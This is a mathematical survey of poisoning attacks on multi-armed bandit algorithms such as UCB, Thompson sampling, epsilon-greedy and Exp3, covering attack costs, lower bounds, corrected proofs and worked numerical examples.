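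The second phase needs one more change, because the attacker's contribution C/√N₁ vanishes as arm 1 is pulled more, but the allowance for noise does not. With σ = 1 and a million rounds, a margin of 9 would leave arm 1 with a chance of about 10⁻¹⁹ per round, far below 0.4.

The solution is to keep the term −Δ√N₁, which Zuo's simplified margin drops. After T^0.8 pulls, this term is −ΔT^0.4, or about −251Δ when T is one million, and it outweighs the noise for any fixed gap once T is large. Arm 1 then has the higher post-attack average, so Thompson sampling pulls it in more than half of the remaining rounds, and that share approaches one as T grows.

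Keeping this term also improves the first phase. For a fixed gap, the ordinary width β is now enough, because Δ√N₁ grows much faster than √N₁ · β(N₁), which grows like √log N₁. With σ = 1, two arms and δ = 0.05, arm 1's noise adds at most about 3.1 to the margin when Δ = 1 and 4.4 when Δ = 0.1, whatever the horizon. The target's noise adds almost nothing when the target has nearly all the pulls.

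The repaired argument works even at an ordinary horizon of a million rounds. For σ = Δ = 1, the worst noise that the concentration event allows raises the one-pull margin from 0.37 to about 3.5. The second pull then comes after four or five thousand rounds, compared with the 300,000 rounds in the first phase. The later waits are shorter, and after about 25 pulls arm 1 is ahead.

### Rounds that depend on each other

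Zuo bounds the number of wins in each phase with Hoeffding's inequality, whose basic form assumes independent rounds, but here the chance of a win depends on earlier pulls and the attacker's response to them. *Unifying PAC and Regret*, a 2017 paper on reinforcement learning, handles sequences of this kind with a martingale argument. It subtracts each outcome from its probability given the past, which leaves differences with mean zero.

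If arm 1's chance of winning never falls below p, whatever has happened before, then its number of wins is at least as likely to reach any given level as the number of heads in equally many independent tosses of a coin with heads probability p. When the expected number of heads is m, a standard bound shows that the chance of fewer than m/2 heads is at most exp(−m/8), so the chance of fewer than m/2 wins is also at most exp(−m/8).

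The coin-toss bound, exp(−m/8), also works for larger budgets than Hoeffding's inequality does. It only requires the expected number of wins, m, to be large, whereas Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of order √T and so gives no useful bound when m is smaller than that.

### The threshold at √2

The constant 0.1 in the theorem is far from the best possible. Suppose the attacker lowers arm 1's first reward by Δ + c√log T. The margin is then c√log T, and arm 1's chance of winning a round is about T^(−c²/2), up to a factor of order 1/√log T. If the margin stayed the same after every win, arm 1 would collect about T^(1 − c²/2) further pulls over T rounds. The exponent changes from positive to negative as c passes √2.

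The table gives the expected number of further pulls at a fixed margin, using exact Gaussian tails.

| c | A million rounds | A trillion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 355,000 | 300 billion |
| 0.5 | 32,000 | 4.3 billion |
| 1 | 101 | 73,000 |
| 1.2 | 4.1 | 142 |
| √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 5 in 100 million | 4 in 100 trillion |

Below the threshold, dilution greatly increases the actual number of pulls, but it doesn't move the threshold, because the attack collapses only if a first further pull occurs.

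With the repairs above, the theorem holds for any fixed c below √2, provided T is large enough for the given Δ and σ. The number of pulls of arm 1 grows like a power of T, which dilutes the attack, and the algorithm then pulls arm 1 most of the time. Zuo's first phase, which requires T^0.8 pulls, would allow any c below about 0.63, since c²/2 must stay under 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality becomes too weak at c = 1, where the expected number of pulls falls to about √T.

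In the other direction, an attacker who knows T can succeed at a cost of Δ + √(2 log T) plus a constant multiple of σ to cover noise. The target's draws vary widely in its first few rounds, but those rounds are too few to matter. So for two arms with a fixed gap and noise scale, the minimum cost is Δ + √(2 log T), up to an amount that doesn't grow with T.

### From 0.1 to 4

The constant in Zuo's lower bound is about a fourteenth of √2, and the 4 in Zuo's attack is about 2.8 times √2. For a million rounds, the margin is 0.37 with the lower bound's constant, 5.26 with √2 and 14.9 with the attack's constant. The lower bound's constant is small because the proof uses convenient exponents, and the attack's is large because the attack covers every horizon and allows for an unlucky draw for the target.

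To cover every horizon, Zuo uses failure probabilities proportional to 1/t², which raises the margin for each draw from √(2 log t) to 2√log t. Probabilities that shrink only slightly faster than 1/t also have a finite sum, and using them could reduce the constant from 2 to nearly √2. Accounting for the target's draw doubles the margin, but this is necessary only while the target has few pulls.

Even without most of that doubling, the margin that Zeng and colleagues (2025) use for an arm with one pull is slightly above 2√log T. The average wait at that margin is longer than T² rounds.

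The same caution explains why the 2026 attack by Zeng and colleagues gives each competitor about 4 log T / ρ² fake records, where ρ is how far the target's average is above the bottom of the reward scale. Counting expected wins suggests about 2 log T / ρ² would be enough. When the target's own mean is close to the bottom of the scale, using this smaller number and rebalancing the records would reduce the total by about 21%.

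### Other goals, more arms and unknown horizons

The theorem guarantees that arm 1 is played in at least a tenth of the rounds, but the repaired argument shows that it is played in nearly all of them. For c below √2, arm 1 typically recovers within about T^(c²/2) rounds, up to factors smaller than any power of T, which is a vanishing fraction of all rounds. After that, the algorithm rarely plays the target arm, so an attacker with this budget can't cause linear regret either.

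Zuo again states without proof that the result generalizes to more than two arms. Suppose m arms are strictly better than the target. If the total cost is below the sum of Δₐ + c√log T over those arms, the cost on at least one of them is below Δₐ + c√log T, and that arm recovers. As with UCB, raising the target's rewards barely reduces the total cost. To leading order, the cost of a successful attack is therefore at least m√(2 log T) plus the sum of the m gaps.

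As with UCB, an attacker who doesn't know the horizon faces a higher cost. No successful anytime attack on Thompson sampling can keep its cost within a fixed multiple of √log T at every horizon T. Suppose an attack did, with cost always below M√log T for some fixed M. While arm 1 goes unpulled, its post-attack average stays fixed and its chance of being pulled in a round doesn't shrink to zero, so the learner eventually pulls it again and its pull count grows without limit. Once the count exceeds M², the attacker's contribution to the normalised margin is below √log T, and the learner pulls arm 1 in about √T of the next T rounds, apart from factors smaller than any power of T. Those pulls dilute the attack, and arm 1 recovers.

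## Limits that hold for any learner with low regret

The lower bounds for UCB and Thompson sampling depend on how each learner chooses arms. Other limits follow from low clean regret alone. A learner with low clean regret quickly abandons an arm that looks inferior, and a strong attacker can exploit this however the learner chooses arms. Such a learner is also rarely misled by unlucky rewards, which sets a minimum cost for attackers who can't see a reward before changing it.

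### A ceiling from clean regret

Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, prove that a strong attacker can cause linear regret for any learner that has low regret without an attack. If the learner's regret without an attack is at most R, with R ≤ T/16, with probability at least 1 − δ, then there is a two-arm problem in which a budget of 2R is enough to do this with probability at least 1 − δ.

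The proof uses two problems without noise.

| | Arm 1 pays | Arm 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Problem B | 1/4 | 3/8 |

In problem A, each pull of arm 2 adds 1/8 to the regret, so the learner pulls arm 2 at most 8R times. In problem B, arm 2 is the better arm. Whenever the learner pulls it, the attacker lowers the reward from 3/8 to 1/8, at a cost of 1/4. The learner then receives exactly the rewards of problem A and behaves as it would there, so it pulls arm 2 at most 8R times and the attack costs at most 2R. In the other T − 8R rounds, which are at least half of the total, the learner pulls arm 1 and adds 1/8 to its regret each time. Its regret is therefore at least T/16.

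With noisy rewards the attacker subtracts the same 1/4 and leaves the noise alone, and the argument doesn't change.

The printed proof has a small flaw. In a linear bandit, each arm's mean is the product of a feature vector, which the learner knows, and a parameter, which it doesn't. The two problems in the paper differ in a feature vector, so the learner could tell them apart before the first round. The proof works if they differ in the parameter instead. For example, both problems can use the feature vectors (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2), with the parameter (1/2, 1/4) in problem A and (1/2, 3/4) in problem B. The flaw doesn't affect the plain bandit, which has no feature vectors.

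The attacker's method here is the oracle attack of Jun and colleagues, with a margin equal to the gap. Let Δ be the better arm's true lead over the target, and let R(ε) be the learner's clean regret in a problem where that arm is instead worse than the target by ε. For any margin ε, counting pulls as before gives

cost ≤ R(ε) · (1 + Δ/ε).

Setting ε = Δ gives the factor of 2.

For a fixed margin ε and a learner with logarithmic regret, this upper bound is of order log T. Against UCB, a margin of 3σ√log T lowers it to the cost of one pull, Δ + 3σ√log T. No margin lowers it this far against ε-greedy, whose exploratory pulls keep R(ε) at about cε log T or more. The bound is therefore at least about cΔ log T for every margin.

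The result also implies that a learner with clean regret of order √T can't withstand every attack with a budget of that order unless it is given the budget in advance. A learner that is given the budget can explore more as a precaution, but this also raises its clean regret.

### Attacking without knowing the learner

The attacker in this argument doesn't use the learner's rule but does use the arms' means. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, give an attack that needs neither. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm a, the attacker subtracts

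(pre-attack average of a) − (target's average) + β(Nₐ) + β(N_K),

or nothing if this is negative. Here β is the width from the concentration event. On that event, the amount subtracted always exceeds the true gap, and the excess is at most 2β(Nₐ) + 2β(N_K). The attacker has to know only σ and the number of arms, and to choose δ.

According to their theorem, if the learner has logarithmic regret with probability at least 1 − δ, the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ and costs

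O( Σₐ (Δₐ⁺ + 4β(1)) · log T ).

Liu and Shroff conclude that no good learner is immune to such attacks. In simulations of 100,000 rounds with σ = 0.1, their attack succeeded against UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy. It cost slightly more than the attack Jun and colleagues designed for ε-greedy, and much more than the one they designed for UCB.

The high cost on UCB points to a problem with the theorem. The attack makes the arm look worse than the target by a margin that consists only of the allowances for sampling error, which shrink as the arm's pull count N grows. When the target has far more pulls, this margin in average reward is about 4σ√(log N / N). UCB's bonus for the arm at round t is 3σ√(log t / N), which shrinks almost as fast. UCB therefore pulls the arm again whenever 3√log t exceeds 4√log N, that is, whenever N is below t^(9/16).

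By this calculation, which is not in the paper, UCB pulls the arm about T^(9/16) times, and the cost grows at the same rate if the gap is positive. The count would still grow as a power of T even if the sampling errors favoured the attacker as much as the concentration event allows. Subtracting a small extra constant each time restores the logarithmic cost for UCB.

For other learners a second difficulty remains, because the altered rewards drift as the attacker's estimates improve, while a standard regret guarantee assumes that each arm's rewards keep the same distribution. Rangi and colleagues avoid both problems when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their attacker replaces every non-target reward with 0. The learner then faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the other arms never pay anything, and its regret guarantee applies directly. Against a learner with the usual logarithmic regret,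 the expected cost is

O( (K − 1) · log T / μ_K² ),

where μ_K is the target's mean. This attacker doesn't need to estimate anything, but the cost is high when the target itself pays little. Rangi and colleagues also describe a gentler version that subtracts about twice the estimated gap, which leaves a margin as wide as the gap itself.

### The cost of having to beat every learner

An attacker who doesn't know which algorithm the learner uses must plan for the one that is hardest to attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) works out the attack cost in this case for adversarial bandits, where each arm has a loss between 0 and 1 in every round and the sequence of losses, fixed before the game, can follow any pattern. A learner's regret is its total loss over T rounds minus that of the best single arm. The attacker knows only that this regret is O(T^α) for some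 α between 1/2 and 1.

Suppose first that the target arm's loss never rises above 1 − ρ, for some ρ > 0. The attacker sets every other arm's loss to 1 whenever the learner pulls it. The regret guarantee holds for every sequence of losses, including the altered one. Each pull of another arm adds at least ρ to the regret, so the learner makes O(T^α/ρ) such pulls. Each adds at most 1 to the attack cost, so the total cost is also O(T^α/ρ).

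Ma and Zhou then show that no attacker that succeeds against all learners with regret O(T^α) can improve on the rate T^α. Their example is Exp3, a standard learner that chooses arms at random and lowers an arm's probability exponentially as its estimated total loss grows. A parameter η sets how strongly the probabilities respond to these losses. When η is of order T^(−α), they respond slowly, but Exp3 still has regret O(T^α).

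Take a non-target arm whose true loss is always 0. Any loss that Exp3 receives from this arm comes from the attacker, so the total loss it receives there equals the attacker's spending on the arm. If Exp3 starts with equal probabilities for all K arms, their lemma then gives

E[pulls of the arm] ≥ T/K − ηT · E[attack cost on the arm].

Under a successful attack, the left side divided by T tends to zero, so the expected cost must be at least about 1/(Kη), which is of order T^α.

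In the paper's experiments on an Exp3 learner with two arms, the attack cost was 185 over 1,000 rounds, 872 over 10,000, 3,670 over 100,000 and 14,500 over 1,000,000. The cost rose by factors of 4.7, 4.2 and 4.0, which are falling towards the factor of 3.2 that the theoretical √T rate would give. If the target's loss can reach the maximum of 1, the attacker sometimes has to lower that loss as well. The best attack in the paper then has a cost of O(T^((1+α)/2)), or T^(3/4) for α = 1/2, and it is not known whether a lower-cost attack exists.

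The lower bound shows that some learner with regret T^α has a high attack cost, not that every such learner does. An attacker who can't rule that learner out needs a budget large enough to attack it. Among learners with logarithmic regret on random rewards, ε-greedy is an example, since Zuo proves that its attack cost is at least order log T.

An attacker who doesn't know which algorithm the learner uses also has trouble choosing a margin. With σ = Δ = 1 and a million rounds, a margin of 1 costs 249 against UCB but about 28 against ε-greedy with c = 1, which makes about 14 exploratory pulls of the arm. A margin of 11.15 costs 12.15 against UCB but about 168 against ε-greedy. Any single margin therefore costs more than necessary against at least one of the two learners.

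### A floor from bad luck

Consider an attacker who sees which arm the learner pulled but must choose how to change the reward before seeing it. The rewards are Gaussian with noise scale σ, the target arm is worse than the best arm by Δ, and the changes total at most C. The learner's clean regret then sets a minimum for C. The bound below does not seem to have been published.

The simplest attack lowers a single reward by C. The learner can't distinguish this from an unattacked game in which the noise in that reward happened to be lower by C. A Gaussian density is smaller at distance C from its centre than at the centre by a factor of exp(−C²/2σ²), so noise has the same effect as the attack with roughly that probability. If the attack makes the learner pull the target for half the game, the same noise does too, and the learner loses at least ΔT/2. A learner can therefore have logarithmic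 regret only if the probability of such noise is at most of order (log T)/T.

The same reasoning covers attacks that change many rewards and adapt as they go. Let α_t be the change in round t. Given everything that has happened before, the learner receives a Gaussian reward whose centre the attacker has moved by α_t. We can compare how likely the learner's whole record is with the attack and without it, a technique called a change of measure. The logarithm of the ratio is

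Σ α_t² / (2σ²) − Σ α_t z_t / σ,

where z_t is the noise in round t in units of σ. The first sum is at most C²/2σ², because a sum of squares is never larger than the square of the sum. It reaches this value only if the attacker spends everything on one reward. The second sum has mean zero and a standard deviation of at most C/σ, so it matters less once C is large compared with σ.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on statistical tests, turns this comparison into a precise bound. Let p be the probability that the learner pulls the target in at least half the rounds under attack, and q the same probability without an attack. Then

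C ≥ σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Pulling the target in half the rounds costs the learner ΔT/2, so q is at most 2R(T)/(ΔT). If the clean regret R(T) is logarithmic, Φ⁻¹(q) is therefore at or below about −√(2 log T), and for any fixed success probability p,

C ≥ (1 − o(1)) · σ√(2 log T).

For a million rounds with σ = Δ = 1 and a clean regret of 124, about that of UCB, q is at most 0.00025. An attack that succeeds with probability 0.9 then needs a budget of at least 4.8.

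Replacing "half the rounds" with any other fixed fraction leaves the leading term unchanged, so the lower bound also holds for an attacker who only wants linear regret. The bound also applies to weak attackers, since they choose their changes even earlier. If the clean regret grows like T^r for some r below 1, the same steps give a lower bound of σ√(2(1 − r) log T).

The upper and lower bounds use the learner's clean regret in different problems. The upper bound depends on how quickly the learner would reject the better arm if that arm really were as bad as the attacker makes it look, while the lower bound depends on how rarely the learner chooses a worse arm in the problem it actually faces.

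### The tail of the regret distribution

The closest published result to the lower bound is in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021), which uses a change of measure to find how often a good learner fails by chance, with no attacker involved. The results apply to "optimized" learners, which pull inferior arms as rarely as any consistently good learner can. For Gaussian rewards, this means about 2σ² log T / Δ² pulls of an arm with gap Δ.

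For these learners, the probability that regret exceeds x is roughly 1/x, for x up to values proportional to T. The probability of linear regret is therefore roughly 1/T, and it could not be much higher for any learner with logarithmic expected regret.

The proof for two arms imagines a problem in which the better arm's mean has dropped to g below the other arm's. An optimized learner would pull that arm about 2σ² log T / g² times. For the noise to produce the same rewards in the real problem, each of them has to come out lower by Δ + g, which happens with a probability of about

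exp( −(2σ² log T / g²) · (Δ + g)² / (2σ²) ) = T^(−((Δ + g)/g)²).

As g grows, the exponent approaches −1. Very large regret is therefore most likely to occur when the better arm gives very low rewards at the start and the learner hardly ever tries it again. An attack that makes only a small total change to the rewards works the same way. Fan and Glynn also consider the case where the inferior arm looks too good. This would take a number of lucky rewards proportional to T, so its probability falls exponentially with T. For the same reason, an attack that raises the target's rewards requires a large total change.

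More exploration makes the tail lighter. Fan and Glynn show that exploring 1 + b times as much as an optimized UCB rule changes the tail from 1/x to about x^(−(1+b)). The probability q in the floor then falls to about T^(−(1+b)), and the floor rises to

σ√(2(1 + b) log T).

The UCB rule with a bonus of 3σ√(log t / N) pulls an inferior arm about 9σ² log T / Δ² times, which is 4.5 times as often as an optimized learner. Setting 1 + b = 4.5 gives 3σ√log T, the leading term of the minimum attack cost for this rule. Thompson sampling with draws matched to the noise is an optimized learner, and its attack cost is σ√(2 log T) to leading order. So for two arms, the lower bound matches the minimum attack cost in both cases, up to terms that grow more slowly than √log T. A learner that explores more to guard against bad luck has a higher attack cost, but the cost grows only as the square root of the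 amount of exploration.

The lower bound is weaker with several arms. If m arms are better than the target, all of them must do badly at once, and Fan and Glynn find that the probability of this is about T^(−m) for KL-UCB, an optimized relative of UCB. The lower bound then becomes σ√(2m log T). An attacker who suppresses each of the m arms separately changes the rewards by a total of about mσ√(2 log T), which is √m times the lower bound. The gap arises because the bound on the sum of squares allows for an attacker who puts the whole change into one reward, and changing a single reward cannot suppress several arms.

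### Why the floor fails for a strong attacker

The lower bound depends on the attacker choosing each change before seeing the reward, because such a change can only shift a Gaussian reward. A strong attacker sees the reward first and can fit the change to the noise, producing rewards that would never occur by chance.

Consider a learner that runs UCB unless its first reward is an exact multiple of 0.001, in which case it pulls arm 2 for the rest of the game. A Gaussian reward is an exact multiple of 0.001 with probability zero, so this learner's clean regret is the same as UCB's. A strong attacker whose target is arm 2 can round the first reward to the nearest multiple, at an attack cost of at most 0.0005, and the learner then pulls arm 2 in every later round. An attacker who can't see the reward can't do this, because subtracting a number chosen in advance leaves the probability of an exact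 multiple at zero.

This learner is contrived, but it shows that low clean regret alone doesn't guarantee any minimum cost against a strong attacker. The lower bounds for UCB and Thompson sampling still hold against strong attackers because both learners use only averages and pull counts, and seeing a reward before corrupting it doesn't lower the cost of shifting an average.

### Thompson sampling when the noise is large

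The floor seems to conflict with the cost of attacking Thompson sampling. Attacking the Gaussian version costs Δ + √(2 log T) plus a term that doesn't grow with T, whatever the noise scale σ. When σ is above 1 and T is large enough, this is less than σ√(2 log T). An attacker can achieve this cost without seeing the rewards, so the strong attacker's advantage can't explain the difference.

The explanation is that the learner no longer has logarithmic regret. Without any attack, arm 1's first reward may by chance be lower than its mean by Δ + √(2 log T), and then the learner will probably never pull arm 1 again. With noise scale σ, this has a probability of about T^(−1/σ²), up to factors smaller than any power of T. The loss is then about ΔT, so the expected regret is at least of order

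T^(1 − 1/σ²).

For σ = 2, this is T^(3/4). With Δ = 1 and a million rounds, a first reward this low has a probability of about 0.0009, which alone adds more than 800 to the expected regret. Over a trillion rounds, it adds more than ten million. If the draws matched the noise, total regret would be only about 110 over a million rounds and 220 over a trillion.

Substituting r = 1 − 1/σ² into the lower bound on attack cost for learners with regret of order T^r gives √(2 log T), which agrees with the cost of the attack. At high noise, Thompson sampling's narrow draws reduce the attack cost, but they also mean that chance alone misleads the algorithm fairly often.

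Fan and Glynn prove a similar result for KL-UCB. If the best arm's rewards have a larger variance than the algorithm is designed for, the expected regret grows like a power of T, with an exponent that approaches 1 as the variance increases. This problem does not arise when the unit-variance version of Thompson sampling is used on clicks, because their noise scale is at most 1/2.

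## When the price rises to log T or beyond

An attack whose cost grows only like √log T relies on a few very large changes to rewards. It works only if the learner avoids an arm that looks worse by a large margin and the attacker can lower a reward enough to create that margin. The first condition fails for the ε-greedy learner, which explores at random however bad an arm looks. The second fails when rewards are on a fixed scale, as with clicks or star ratings. In both cases, the attack cost grows at least like log T, and if the target arm's rewards are at the bottom of the scale, it grows like a power of T.

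### Exploration that ignores the rewards

With εₜ = cK/t, ε-greedy makes about c log T exploratory pulls of each arm, and a wider margin doesn't prevent any of them. The attack on ε-greedy that Jun and colleagues published in 2018 therefore uses almost no margin. After each pull of a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts the smallest amount that brings the arm's average down to

(target's average) − 2β(N_K).

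This attack is the same as their attack on UCB, but without the parameter Δ₀. On the concentration event, the target then always has the highest average, so the algorithm pulls it in every greedy round and pulls the other arms only when exploring. By the same steps as for UCB, the cost on an arm with N pulls is at most N(Δ⁺ + 4β(N)). Since N is about c log T, the term NΔ⁺ is about cΔ⁺ log T, while 4Nβ(N) grows only like √(log T · log log T).

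Zuo proves a lower bound of the same order for two arms, again for all sufficiently large T:

If the attacker spends at most cΔ log T / 6, then with probability 0.8 ε-greedy pulls arm 1 more than T/4 times.

The first step of the proof is to bound the number of exploratory pulls. In round t, the learner explores a given arm with probability c/t, independently of earlier rounds. With high probability, the number of exploratory pulls of that arm therefore lies between ½c log T and 2c log T.

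Now suppose the target gets at least 3T/4 of the pulls, and let t be the last greedy round in which the learner chooses it. Any later pulls of the target are exploratory, and there are at most 2c log T of them, so t is above T/2. A greedy choice compares averages only, so the target had the higher post-attack average in round t. Replacing the averages with true means, as in the proof for UCB, gives

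C₁ + C₂ ≥ N₁ · (Δ − 2β(N₁)).

Here C₁ and C₂ are again the attacker's spending on the two arms. Arm 1 has at least ½c log T pulls, and once 3β(N₁) is below Δ, the bracket is at least Δ/3. Multiplying the two gives cΔ log T / 6. (The printed proof uses the pull count at round T, although it needs the count at round t. Counting at round T/2 instead fixes this and changes log T by only 0.7.)

The condition on β makes the threshold for "sufficiently large" very high. With σ = Δ = c = 1, the condition requires about 278 pulls of arm 1, and the proof guarantees that many only after about 10²⁴¹ rounds.

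An argument not in the paper improves the constant from 1/6 to 1. As T grows, the number of exploratory pulls gets close to c log T and β(N₁) shrinks to zero, so the lower bound approaches cΔ log T. The cost of the 2018 attack has the same leading term. For two arms, the minimum attack cost is therefore the gap Δ times the number of exploratory pulls, to leading order. Without an attack, the learner loses Δ on each exploratory pull of the worse arm, so its total loss from exploration is about equal to the minimum attack cost.

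This cost need not be small when the gap is small, because the learner then has to explore more. After c log t exploratory pulls, the better arm's average falls below the other arm's true mean with probability about t^(−cΔ²/2σ²), when Δ is small compared with σ. For logarithmic regret, c must be at least about 2σ²/Δ², which is 200 when σ = 1 and Δ = 0.1. With c = 200, ε-greedy makes about 1,765 exploratory pulls of each arm over a million rounds, allowing for the early rounds in which ε is capped at 1. The attack then costs about 176, compared with about 11 for UCB.

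### Rewards on a fixed scale

When every reward must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can't lower an arm's average below 0. The target arm's mean, μ_K, can therefore exceed a non-target arm's average by at most μ_K, so UCB keeps returning to the non-target arm. Rangi and colleagues study this case with a bonus of √(8 log t / N), and their attack replaces every non-target reward with 0.

The margin-times-pulls calculation gives the cost of this attack against UCB. With two arms and no noise, UCB stops returning to arm 1 only when

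√(8 log T / N₁) ≤ μ_K + √(8 log T / N_K).

The last term is the target's own bonus, which disappears as T grows. Arm 1 therefore gets about 8 log T / μ_K² pulls, each of which costs the attacker μ₁ on average, for a total of about

8μ₁ log T / μ_K².

A smaller margin would increase the total cost, so this is also the minimum to leading order. The table lists solutions to the condition for a million rounds, with the target's bonus included. The last column shows the one-pull attack, which would be possible if the learner accepted any number as a reward.

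| Mean of arm 1 | Mean of the target | Pulls of arm 1 | Cost between 0 and 1 | Cost if unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 424 | 254 | 10.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 9,040 | 1,810 | 10.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 42,900 | 2,150 | 10.5 |

The last row could describe two news articles with click-through rates of 5% and 4%. The attacker has to erase about 2,150 clicks, and UCB still shows the better article to nearly 43,000 of the million visitors.

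The cost is also of order log T for Gaussian Thompson sampling, because the algorithm still pulls arm 1 about 2 log T / μ_K² times when the margin is at most μ_K. For ε-greedy, the fixed scale makes little difference as long as the target's mean is well above 0, because the attack needs hardly any margin.

### Why no cheaper attack on UCB works

The lower bound by Rangi and colleagues depends on a property they call conservativeness. UCB pulls every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards between 0 and 1 an attacker chooses. With K arms, this holds once t/(log t)² ≥ 36K², which means from about round 12,900 for two arms and about round 644,000 for ten.

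The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that k of the arms have fewer than log(t/2) pulls each by round t.

1. Divide the rounds from t/2 to 3t/4 into k log(t/2) blocks of equal length. The k arms have fewer pulls in total than there are blocks, so in at least one block UCB pulls none of them.
2. Throughout that block, each of the k arms has a bonus above √8, or about 2.83. Its average is at least 0, so its index is also above 2.83.
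3. Any other arm has an average of at most 1. After 8 log(3t/4) + 1 pulls, its bonus is below 1 and its index below 2, so UCB can't choose it again in this block.
4. The remaining K − k arms can therefore fill at most (K − k)(8 log(3t/4) + 1) rounds. The block has t/(4k log(t/2)) rounds, which is more than this for large t.

The argument holds for any rewards bounded above and below, whether or not they are random. The bounds are needed because an unbounded reward could push an index far below 2.83.

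By the theorem, UCB then keeps sublinear regret if the attacker changes rewards by a total of at most (log T)^(1−ε), for any fixed ε between 0 and 1. After an initial period that takes up a vanishing fraction of the rounds, every arm has been pulled more than C times, where C is the attacker's budget. The attacker can shift the average of an arm pulled N times by at most C/N. Since C/N is now below 1, it is at most √(C/N), which is at most √(log t / N). UCB's exploration bonus is √8 times √(log t / N), so the attacker can cancel only about a third of it. The remaining bonus is large enough for the usual UCB analysis, which limits each inferior arm to order log T further pulls.

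A budget such as log T / log log T is smaller than log T but larger than (log T)^(1−ε), so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. Comparing the two arms' UCB indices at the inferior arm's last pull extends the result to such budgets. If UCB pulls the inferior arm in a fixed fraction of the rounds, it must pull the better arm at least about 8 log T times, because the inferior arm's average is at most 1. Lowering the better arm's average by the gap Δ then requires a total change to its rewards of at least about 8Δ log T. If the better arm also gets a fixed fraction of the pulls, the total change is proportional to T.

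Rangi and colleagues extend their bound to attackers whose budget is limited only on average. By Markov's inequality, an attack with expected cost (log T)^(1−ε) costs more than (log T)^(1−ε/2) in at most a fraction (log T)^(−ε/2) of runs, on average. Those runs contribute at most order T·(log T)^(−ε/2) to the expected regret, which is sublinear. The printed proof claims the stronger bound T^(1−β) for a constant β > 0, but this doesn't follow, because (log T)^(−ε/2) shrinks more slowly than T^(−β) for every such β. The conclusion is still correct, but the convergence is slow. For ε = 1/2, the factor (log T)^(−ε/2) is 0.52 at a million rounds.

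### Attacking without observing the learner

Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, remove another of the attacker's advantages. Their attacker doesn't see which arms the learner pulls and alters rewards only during phases fixed in advance. Earlier, a weak attacker who wanted the best arm to look poor had to corrupt its reward in every round, at a cost of order T. According to Zeng and colleagues (2026), the cost of the observation-free attack on UCB is only of order

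K log T / ρ²,

where ρ is the distance of the target's mean from the bottom of the scale.

The attacker can reduce the attack cost by controlling when the learner explores. The noise-free scheme below is a reconstruction, not the published algorithm, but its cost is of the same order. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that UCB uses the bonus 3σ√(log t / N), with n = 9σ² log T / ρ².

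1. For the first Kn rounds, the attacker replaces every reward with 0. All the averages are equal, so UCB pulls the arm with the fewest pulls, and each arm ends up with n pulls.
2. For the next ρn/(1 − ρ) rounds, a pull of the target pays 1 and a pull of any other arm pays 0. UCB stays with the target almost immediately, and the target's average rises to ρ.
3. From then on, the attacker does nothing. The target's average stays at ρ, and no competitor's bonus exceeds ρ before round T.

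With two arms, σ = 1/2, a target mean of 0.5 and a million rounds, n is about 125 and the attacker intervenes for about 375 rounds. The attacker has moved all the learner's exploration to the start of the game, so it doesn't need to watch for exploration later.

The opening phase is long when ρ is small. Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that the attack cost stops being sublinear once ρ is of order √(K log T / T), and that it is undefined when the target's mean is exactly at the bottom. In their simulations of the hardest of these cases, UCB still pulled other arms under this attack.

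Zeng and colleagues (2025) note that the attack applies to "mean-based" learners, a class that includes UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy.

### Fake records instead of altered rewards

In the fake-data model of Zeng and colleagues (2025), the attacker adds fake records and can choose any arm and any permitted reward for each one. The learner treats each record as a genuine pull, so the record changes the arm's average reward and raises its pull count, which shrinks its exploration bonus.

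Cost can now mean either the number of fake records or their total reward deviation. The number of records measures how many accounts or interactions the attacker has to fake. The reward deviation adds up the distance between each fake reward and the named arm's true mean, and is closer to the attack cost used so far. If fake rewards had no limits, one extreme record per competitor would be enough for any known horizon, so the number of records wouldn't grow with T, while the deviation would grow like √log T. If rewards are on a fixed scale, the deviation is at most the number of records times the width of the scale.

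The simplest attack in the 2025 paper waits until UCB has pulled a non-target arm N = log T / δ₀² times. The attacker then adds, all at once, enough records with the lowest reward r_min to bring the arm's average down to

ℓ = (target's average) − 2β(N_K) − 3σδ₀.

By the suppression result for UCB, the learner doesn't return to the arm before round exp(Nδ₀²), which is T. The definition of an average gives the number of records as

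N · (arm's average − ℓ) / (ℓ − r_min).

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, σ = 1/2, δ₀ = 0.2 and the game lasts a million rounds. The attacker waits for 346 pulls. If the arm's average is 0.6 and the target's is 0.5, and we ignore sampling error, then ℓ is 0.2 and the attacker adds 692 fake rewards of 0. The attack cost is 692 if measured in records, or about 415 if measured in reward deviation. The attacker can look less suspicious by mixing in higher fake rewards, but if they average 0.1 instead of 0, the attack needs twice as many records.

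The level ℓ must stay above r_min, so 3σδ₀ must be smaller than ρ, the target's distance from r_min. The arm must therefore be pulled more than 9σ² log T / ρ² times, the same count that limits attacks that alter rewards. Both costs are of order log T for each arm when ρ and δ₀ are fixed.

The formal guarantee does not cover rewards between 0 and 1. It assumes that r_min is below μ_K − 3β(1) − 3σδ₀, but with σ = 1/2, 3β(1) is at least 3.4 for any permitted failure probability, so no target on this scale can satisfy the assumption. Zeng and colleagues (2025) offer a weaker condition that uses the target's pull count at the time of the injection. This condition can hold because β is much smaller by then.

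They also consider a site that would notice a burst of bad ratings. The attacker can then add only a few records per batch and must pause between batches. A pause is safe only if the first batch pushes the arm far enough below the target, which a small batch may not do. In the example above, ten zeros lower the arm's average only from 0.6 to 0.583, and UCB would return to the arm during the pause.

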